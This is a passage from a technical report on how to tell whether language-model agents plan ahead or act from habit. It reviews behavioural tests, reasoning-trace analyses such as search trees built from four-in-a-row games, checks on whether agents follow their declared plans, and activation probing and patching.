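These results differ from those in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), where every model tested except DeepSeek outperformed people at a card-sorting task with hidden rule changes. Card sorting is a well-known test with a handful of possible rules, while Ye's agents had a large set of tools and a long history of their own calls.

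Neither experiment is a strict devaluation test, because the agent experiences the failures and could adapt by learning which action now works, without looking ahead. Adaptation is therefore not evidence of lookahead, although persistence is evidence of a routine.

Momennejad and colleagues came closer to devaluation. Their prompts described a building in which room 1 led through room 3 to room 5, which held $10, while room 2 led through room 4 to room 6, which held $50. The model then learned about a change in one of two ways:

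- **The reward changes:** room 5 now holds $100.
- **The route changes:** room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 leads to room 5.

In both cases the best choice from the lobby switches from room 2 to room 1, although the prompt never describes the new journey from the lobby. The distinction between reward changes and route changes matters because an agent could use a strategy that falls between relying on stored values and fully simulating the journey. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a learner that stores which places each choice eventually leads to, but not the steps along the way. This learner can adjust at once when a reward changes, since it only has to revalue the destination, but when a route changes, its stored destinations are wrong.

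GPT-4 averaged 0.67 when rewards changed and 0.60 when routes changed. The scores varied too much for this difference to be meaningful. In the six-room building, guessing would be right half the time. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models had no general planning ability. They suggested that the models did better on small maps because the prompt already listed every path, so the models had to replace only one step.

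### The two-step task and the conditional habit

The two-step task from psychology uses many rounds of choices to distinguish decisions based on stored value from those based on simulation. In each round, a person chooses A or B. A usually leads to state *a* and B to state *b*, but in 30% of rounds the destinations are reversed. The person then makes a second choice, which may bring a reward.

The informative rounds are those with an unusual transition. Suppose a person chooses A, arrives in *b* and gets a reward. Someone who repeats rewarded choices will choose A again, while someone who uses the map will choose B, because B usually leads to *b*.

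| Result of choosing A | Next choice by stored value | Next choice by simulation | Next choice by a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| State *a*, reward | A | A | A |
| State *a*, no reward | B | B | B |
| State *b*, reward | A | B | B |
| State *b*, no reward | B | A | A |

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) gave GPT-3 a text version of this task and concluded that it relied on the model-based approach. *CogBench* (2024) used the same method to score language models on "model-basedness", with 20 rounds per game and 100 simulated games by default.

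The last column of the table shows why such a score doesn't establish lookahead. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that learns a fixed response to each combination of reward and place, such as "after a reward in *b*, choose B". It makes the same choices as the agent that uses the map, but without working out where B leads. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for interpreting AI performance, lists evaluating the first choice with an internal map as a requirement for solving the task, but the fixed-rule agent solves it without doing so.

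Planning also has little advantage in the original task. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, an agent that planned earned a reward in 55.7% of rounds, and one that used simple stored values did so in 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* likewise found that planning did not improve accuracy. In a version with more predictable transitions and rewards, the planner's reward rate rose to 64.9% and the stored-value agent's to 59.4%, but the fixed rule also became more effective.

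The database experiment is open to the same objection. An agent could produce 62 backups against 15 by following the rule "if the text mentions a migration, back up". This is a *conditional habit*, a learned response that depends on some feature of the situation. The investigator can rule out this habit by having the report describe a migration that somebody else completed last week. But the agent might have learned to back up only when told to run a migration itself. One can imagine a more detailed habit that would pass each new control.

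### Replies to the objection

One way to separate lookahead from habit is to change the relationship the habit depends on. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a two-step task in which the transitions occasionally reversed, so that a choice that had usually led to one state now usually led to the other. After a reversal, a fixed response to where the last reward appeared stops working, but an agent that tracks the transitions can still plan. The equivalent test for a database agent would include a setting that determines whether the migration or the report deletes records.

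Another method is to use a situation that occurs only once, so the agent cannot form a habit during the experiment. This works less well for language models than for animals, because a model may already have learned the habit from similar situations in its training text. An invented accounting program has a new name, for example, but its month-end closing may resemble hundreds in that text.

Investigators can also test whether preparation transfers to an unrelated domain where it takes a different form. An agent that copies databases before changing them might record a sensor's old readings before recalibrating it, or photograph the wiring before a technician removes a panel. A habit tied to database commands would not produce these actions, but a broader habit of preserving anything about to change could.

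The most demanding test uses a need that follows only from several rules together. Suppose an agent has to enter some invoices and then close the month in an invented accounting program. The manual contains three rules:

1. Closing a month deletes all drafts.
2. An invoice without a tax code remains a draft.
3. The program adds tax codes overnight.

If the agent closes the month today, it will lose the invoices it has just entered, so it should export them first or wait until tomorrow. No single rule in the manual mentions this loss. The investigator can reverse each rule independently, for example by having the program add tax codes immediately. This gives eight versions of the manual, and the agent needs to export or wait in only one of them.

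An agent that responds to a single rule prepares in four of the eight versions, and one that responds to two rules prepares in two. To prepare only in the version that needs it, the agent must respond to all three rules. With 20 rules there are 1,140 groups of three, so it is implausible that the agent learned a separate response to each group.

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) provides some evidence that language models can combine facts in this way. The researchers gave 11 models two stated relationships and asked about a third that followed from them. Sufficiently large models answered reliably, even when random three-letter strings replaced familiar names. But the models mostly stored the stated links separately and combined them only when a question required it. The accounting agent is not asked whether its invoices will survive, so it may have all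 three rules without combining them to reach the conclusion.

If the agent infers from the rules that it will lose something at a later step, the objection that it acts from habit is weaker. Even if it has a habit of saving anything it expects to lose, a prediction about a later step triggers that habit, and acting on such a prediction is lookahead as defined at the beginning. The agent might instead recognise a familiar pattern in the rules and respond without representing the loss. Success in new domains and with new combinations makes this less likely, but a finite set of tests can't exclude it.

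Knowing how an agent was trained isn't enough to tell whether it plans. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) used a model-free method to train a neural network on a version of the two-step task, and the usual analysis classified the network's behaviour as model-based. The network may have learned to plan, or it may have learned something like Akam and colleagues' fixed rule.

Failing these tests is also inconclusive, because an agent that plans can fail them. *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* shows that an agent that only plans can ignore a devaluation if it attributes the bad experience to a different situation. Similarly, an agent that backs up a disposable database may be planning if it doubts that the database is disposable.

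### Whether the difference is only one of breadth

Each of these replies requires the agent to prepare appropriately in a wider range of situations. The terms "lookahead" and "habit" may therefore just distinguish preparation that generalises widely from preparation that doesn't.

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) gives some support to the view that planning and habit lie on a continuum. It treats the difference between them as one of algorithmic complexity, roughly the length of the simplest procedure that would produce the behaviour. The theory doesn't assume a clear division, though one can develop in its simulations, and people usually fall somewhere in between. A learner that stores destinations and a planner that simulates only a few steps are also intermediate cases.

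Breadth may matter most to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a live database. If the agent prepares whenever preparation would help, in every kind of task it will meet, that person may not care how it does so.

This report defines lookahead by what causes a choice, so an agent that looks ahead and one that acts from habit can behave alike in every situation tested so far and may still differ in the next. They may also differ in how much computation they need, since working out consequences should usually take more when the problem is longer or less familiar. Gemini 3.1 Pro's longer reasoning on renamed planning tasks is consistent with this, although a confused model could also write more.

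Behavioural experiments therefore directly measure how broadly an agent's preparation tracks its later needs, but they support lookahead only by inference. That inference is strongest when the preparation still matches the need after changes that the agent's training is unlikely to have covered. A result such as 62 against 15 on one database task is a much narrower finding, and investigators should report it with the specific changes that the agent's behaviour tracked.

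## Checking behaviour against written plans and internal activations

Besides altering the later need, researchers can look for the cause of an agent's preparation by reading its *reasoning trace*, the text that most agents write before they act. Researchers with access to the model can also examine the numbers it computes internally.

### When the agent gives a reason

Suppose the agent in the migration example writes "I will copy the database first, because I will need it later if the migration fails", and then makes the copy. The sentence mentions a later step and a possible consequence, but it does not prove that the agent looked ahead, because a model's training text contains many such sentences next to backup commands. A habit learned from that text could produce both the sentence and the command, without either causing the other.

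The sentence could also have caused the copy, because a model's earlier text is part of the input for what it writes next. To test this, an investigator can delete the sentence, run the model again from the same point and check whether it still makes the copy.

It matters which words the investigator deletes from the plan. "I will copy the database first" announces an action, and a model that has announced an action will probably carry it out. Only the stated reason for the copy represents a later consequence. If the agent still makes the copy when the reason is deleted, but not when the announcement is deleted, the reason probably did not determine the choice.

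### Turning reasoning into search trees

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with the board game four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to line up four pieces wins. The game is less common online than chess, so a model is less likely to have memorised good moves.

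The researchers held a tournament among 27 models, in which each pair played four games. The developers of 13 of the models release only summaries of the reasoning, so the researchers analysed the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete reasoning traces.

GPT-5 converted each trace into a *search tree*. The first level contains the moves the model considered playing, the second contains the replies it considered for its opponent, and so on. For example, "If I play A, they could block at C or D, or I could play B" becomes a tree with two candidate moves, A and B, and two replies under A. GPT-5 was prompted to include only moves explicitly considered in the trace.

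To check the trees, a person converted 140 traces into trees by hand. GPT-5 produced exactly the same tree for 75% of them, and a typical mismatch involved a single move. GPT-5 made more mistakes at deeper levels, but it added about as many moves as it missed, so these errors should not make the search look too shallow. A program that matched coordinates found 18.1 squares per trace, while the person judged that the model had considered only 6.3 moves. The program's count was higher because the traces also describe pieces already on the board. Searching an agent's reasoning for the word "backup" would similarly count mentions that are not part of a plan.

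The deepest line of play in a trace averaged between 1.00 and 3.48 moves, depending on the model. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often. Once the researchers controlled for the number of candidate moves, searching deeper had no detectable effect on how often models won (*p* = 0.82).

### Two ways to choose a move

The researchers then asked whether the deeper parts of a tree affected the language model's move. They compared several *choice models*, formulas that predict a move from the tree. Each uses a function *h*(*s*) that scores a board position *s* by a weighted count of features such as pieces near the centre and unblocked rows of two or three. The researchers fitted the weights to each language model's moves.

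The *full-tree* choice model starts from the ends of the tree and works back:

- *V*(*s*) = *h*(*s*) if the tree contains nothing after *s*
- *V*(*s*) = the largest *V*(*s*′) if the language model moves next
- *V*(*s*) = the smallest *V*(*s*′) if the opponent moves next

Here *s*′ stands for each position directly after *s* in the tree. The formula assumes that both players choose the best available move.

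The *myopic* choice model uses *V*(*s*) = *h*(*s*) for the position directly after each candidate move and ignores the rest of the tree. Both choice models turn these values into probabilities in the same way:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*V*(*sᵢ*)) / Σⱼ exp(*V*(*sⱼ*)),

where *sᵢ* is the position after candidate move *i* and the sum covers all the candidates.

An invented tree shows how far apart the two predictions can be:

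| Candidate | Score directly after the move | Scores after two possible replies | Full-tree value | Myopic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 and −1 | −1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |

Move A looks better until the opponent makes the stronger reply. The full-tree model gives A a probability of 12%, and the myopic model 88%. If the language model plays A after writing out both replies, the myopic model predicted the choice much better.

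Chen and colleagues fitted a myopic model and a full-tree model to the moves of 13 language models, leaving out Llama-3.3-70B because it had too few usable trees. The myopic model predicted moves better for all 13. On turns where only one of the two predicted the right move, the myopic model was right 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. Earlier research on people playing the same game had found the reverse.

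A third choice model mixes the two values using a weight γ, from 0 (purely myopic choice) to 1 (full use of the tree). In the example, γ = 0.5 gives A and B the same value. The fitted γ was close to zero for every language model.

A poor choice of features could have favoured the myopic model, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a more general set. The myopic model again fitted better for all 13, but γ was 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort and just over 0.2 for two others. The conclusion that language models ignore deeper moves entirely may therefore be too strong for these three.

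A myopic player can still respond to future dangers. An unblocked row of three is already visible on the board, but it matters because one more piece would win. A language model could block the row because it has learned to give this pattern a high value. The apparatus in Lind's simulations gained value in a similar way, from the food that followed it. The models that gave more weight to their opponents' threats also won more games.

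### Deleting parts of the reasoning

The researchers also edited the traces of three language models to test what caused their moves, since accurate prediction alone does not show this. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by candidate move and depth of lookahead. The researchers removed some paragraphs, gave the rest back to the player as its own reasoning, and had it choose again. They always removed the final decision so that the player could not just repeat it. Removing only the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves.

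| Further edit | Moves changed, when editing the chosen move's branch | Moves changed, when editing the largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Restore paragraphs that mention only candidate moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Also restore paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

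Each cell gives the results for the three language models in the same order.

Removing the chosen move's branch from the written reasoning changed many moves, so that text influenced the choice. Restoring only the shallow part of the branch reduced the rate of changed moves to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring deeper text lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points. The players had written out the opponent's replies but usually chose the same move without that text.

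The deeper analysis may still have had an influence when the player first wrote it. For example, a paragraph that concludes "so A looks strong" mentions only a candidate move, so the editing rule would restore it even if the player reached that conclusion by considering the replies. A stricter test would delete the replies and have the player rewrite everything that came after them.

The study also covers only one board game. Its comparison of language models with people is less certain than its comparison between choice models, because search depth was measured differently in the two groups. Earlier researchers inferred a human depth of four to six moves by fitting a model to people's choices, whereas Chen and colleagues read the language models' depth from their text. A language model may also consider moves that it doesn't write down.

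An investigator could apply the same method to the agent that copied the database. If the agent made backups just as often after every mention of a possible failure was deleted, but less often after the announcement was deleted, its stated reason would resemble the deep lines of play in these traces.

### Whether agents carry out a declared plan

A written plan makes a claim about future actions that an investigator can check against the log. Oota and colleagues, whose results on long web-browsing plans appeared earlier, asked agents to declare one of four planning modes before starting a task:

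- **Predefined:** write the whole plan and follow it unchanged.
- **Sequential:** carry out one step, then revise the rest.
- **Hierarchical:** divide the task into subgoals and handle each separately.
- **Search:** draw up several plans, carry out each of them and keep the best result.

The researchers compared three conditions with the same models and tools. In the first, the agent chose each action in turn without declaring a plan. In the second, it declared a mode and wrote a plan, which then became part of its input, but nothing forced it to follow the plan. In the third, the harness imposed the declared mode by controlling the order of work. They ran each condition with three random seeds.

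In the condition with an unenforced plan, a program matched each declared step to the logged actions. It counted a plan as preserved if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, even if it took other actions in between.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
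| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Agents therefore departed from most of their plans on the first three benchmarks. The WebArena figures are less certain because two of the three values in the paper's table fall outside the range of 65.6% to 69.1% given in its discussion.

The exact percentages also depend on judging whether the agent kept to its plan, which is difficult. Two people who judged 100 household runs agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.35, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The program's judgements matched each person's about as well (0.31 and 0.34).

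Writing a plan also had little effect on success. DeepSeek completed 44.0% of the household tasks without a plan and 48.0% with one, and on Mind2Web all three models did slightly worse with a plan. DeepSeek's success rate on the household tasks rose to 72.1% when the harness imposed the declared mode and to 91.8% when the harness always used search. Search benefits from several attempts, but on these tasks it still beat the best of three ordinary attempts, chosen by the same method, by 11.7 to 38.1 percentage points depending on the model.

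Plan quality was a poor guide to task success too. A language-model judge gave DeepSeek's unenforced household plans an average of 2.84 out of 3, although the agent failed more than half of the tasks. The agents also did not fit the planning mode to the task. When the researchers randomly reassigned each model's declarations among the tasks, the expected success rate was about the same.

None of this shows that the agents lacked lookahead. An agent may depart from its plan because it has learned something or looked further ahead, and it would fail the test in either case. Following a plan is not strong evidence of lookahead either, because once "copy the database" is in the plan, the agent can carry it out as an instruction without considering why it is there. Any lookahead probably happened when the model wrote the plan, so an investigator should examine what led the model to include the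 step.

### Reading future actions from activations

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to predict something from these activations. To look for signs of future actions, they save the activations at one point in each of many runs, record what the agent did next, and train the probe to predict those actions. They then test the probe on new runs.

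Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict an agent's next ten moves from its internal activations. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, the model they also used in their key-and-door experiment, and it moved through text-based mazes with a single goal. They took activations from just before the model began its written reasoning and from just after it finished. They trained the probes on 3,000 runs and tested them on another 300.

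The probe predicted all ten moves at once. If it had predicted them one by one, it could have used its prediction of the first move to compute a plausible second one, and its accuracy might have reflected this computation instead of the model's planning.

A prediction of *N* moves counts as correct only if every one is right. With four possible directions, random guessing succeeds with probability 0.25*ᴺ*.

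| Moves predicted | Best accuracy | When the researchers read the activations | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.49% | After reasoning | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | Before reasoning | About 0.1% |

The two accuracies were measured at different moments, so they do not form a single curve. Before reasoning, the same type of probe predicted the next move only 41.5% of the time, but sequences of five or more moves were easier to decode at this earlier point. One interpretation is that the model first represents a rough route and then concentrates on its next move as it reasons.

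An accuracy of 7.3% is about 75 times chance, but chance is too low a baseline because moves in a maze tend to repeat, since the agent often continues down a corridor. If a probe could decode only the next move, with 41.5% accuracy, and the agent repeated its previous move 65% of the time, guessing the same direction for all five moves would be right in about 0.415 × 0.65⁴, or 7.4%, of runs. The 65% is invented, but the example shows that the result needs to be compared with a probe that uses only the next move and the usual patterns of movement.

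The probe might also compute the route itself from information about the positions of the agent and the goal. To check this, the researchers tried probes with one, two and four layers. They argue that the largest probe should have done best if the probes were computing the route. The two-layer probe usually did best, which makes this explanation less likely, although a larger probe can also do worse because it fits its training runs too closely.

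Another set of probes read the model's internal map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because there are only four directions. Still, this kind of probe could help explain why an agent didn't make a backup. If the activations show that the model represented the database as disposable, the agent may have looked ahead but relied on a false premise.

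### Why readable information may go unused

A probe can find information that has no effect on what the model does. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) demonstrated this with rhyming couplets. A model received a first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and had to write a second line that rhymed. In the largest model of each of three families, probes applied at the line break, before any of the second line was written, could predict that line's final word well above the level expected from ordinary text.

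The researchers then used *activation patching*, which replaces activations in one run with those from another to see whether the output changes. They took activations from a run with a different rhyme and inserted them at the line break. If the model relied on the information there, the second line should have ended with the new rhyme.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, although the probes had worked in those models too. Patching the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in those two models. They apparently retrieved the rhyme information from that word when producing the rhyme, and made little or no use of the copy at the line break.

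Arghal and colleagues also tried patching in the maze, using activations from runs where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Patching a single layer at the formatting tokens that the probes had read did not change the agent's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the maze or directly before the action. The probes therefore show that the activations carry information about upcoming moves, but not that this information determines them.

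A model's activations can predict a future output even if the model did not plan it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, but counting by twos does not require the model to plan for any later number.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) avoid probes because a probe's own learning can affect the result. They compress activations into short codes and estimate how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. They found that activations before an answer contained information about distant tokens when the task required it, but mostly about the next token when local grammar was enough. The method still measures association, and the researchers do not treat it as a direct measure of planning.

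### A causal criterion for internal planning

A 2025 paper, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, proposes a stricter standard. A forward pass is the computation that produces one token. On this standard, a model plans within a forward pass only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes both of the following:

1. the model later produces that word or concept
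2. the model first produces earlier text that prepares for it

Hanna and Ameisen, who develop the same standard in detail, call these *forward planning* and *backward planning*. Their example is "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the next word. A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin before writing "is", but it would write "is" whatever the capital was.

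Researchers tested Qwen3 models for planning by changing the strength of *features*, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. Suppressing features for words such as "accountant" made the correct "an" less likely. Strengthening them when the model had wrongly chosen "a" made "an" more likely. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is far more common and the model can choose it by default. The evidence for planning therefore came from cases where the later word required "an".

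In couplets, however, when the researchers replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another, the larger models ended the line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words did. The models therefore showed forward planning but little backward planning.

The backward part matters most for preparation, because an agent can represent that a migration might fail without preparing for it. To show that the representation leads the agent to make backups, a researcher would have to suppress the representation and find that the agent makes fewer backups. The forward part is harder to apply, since the migration may never fail and the agent may never restore a backup.

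Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turn a similar criterion into a procedure in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They look for a feature associated with a later token and suppress that feature at an earlier point. They count the model's behaviour as planning if the next token changes, at least one token in between changes, and the later token disappears.

In one case, Gemma-2-2B wrote code to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which required the number 1 near the end of the line. Eight tokens earlier, the model wrote a comma, which left room for the sorting rule. With the feature for "1" suppressed, it closed the bracket instead and never wrote the 1. On other coding tasks, and on a couplet, the same model selected the later token only on reaching its position.

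The procedure classifies a case as uncertain if the later token already appears in the prompt, because the feature may reflect that mention. This overlap would be a serious problem for agents, whose instructions often name the migration or the page they will publish. The procedure also excludes cases where suppression produces nonsense, since damage to the model could explain the change.

Causal evidence of this kind can show directly that a representation of a later consequence led the agent to prepare, so it can answer the habit objection in a way that behavioural evidence cannot. But researchers still have to establish what the feature represents. A feature they label "migration failure" might respond to the word "migration" in every context, in which case suppressing it would only interrupt a habit. They could test whether the feature is less active when a migration puts nothing at risk.

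These causal studies examined words and code a few tokens ahead. An agent may make a backup dozens of tool calls before using it, with new text entering the model after each call. A representation in one forward pass would explain why the agent made the backup, but not how it later came to use it.

### Combining the three kinds of evidence

Behaviour, written reasons and activations can give conflicting evidence, and none of the three is always the most reliable. The first table lists what each can establish about a backup made before a migration.

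| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in one run | The agent made a copy that could help later | Whether it looked ahead, followed a habit or obeyed an instruction |
| Behaviour when the need changes | How closely the copies track the need | Whether a conditional habit produces the same pattern |
| A written reason | The model produced text that mentions the later need | Whether that text affected the choice |
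| A written reason that the investigator deletes or changes | Whether the choice depends on those words | Whether the model also evaluated the need without writing it down |
| A probe | Information about the later step is readable from the activations | Whether the model uses that information |
| Patching or suppressing activations | Whether the choice depends on the changed activations | What those activations represent, unless other tests establish it |

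The second table suggests how to read the most likely disagreements.

| Disagreement | Likely explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes that it will need the copy, but also copies databases that are in no danger | The reason is a stock phrase, or the agent misjudges the danger | State clearly that nothing is at risk and see whether the copies stop |
| The copies track the need, but the agent gives no reason | The agent evaluates the need without writing it down, or it has a conditional habit | Test new combinations of rules, and suppress any representation of the danger |
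| The agent describes the danger but makes no copy | It decided that a copy was not worth the cost, or failed to act on its own reasoning | Read the rest of the trace, and vary the cost of copying |
| Deleting the reason changes nothing, but suppressing a representation of the danger stops the copies | The choice depended on the representation and not on the written reason | Check that suppression does not also stop unrelated commands |
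| A probe detects the danger, but patching that location changes nothing | The model does not use the information there, or has the same information elsewhere | Patch other locations, or several at once |
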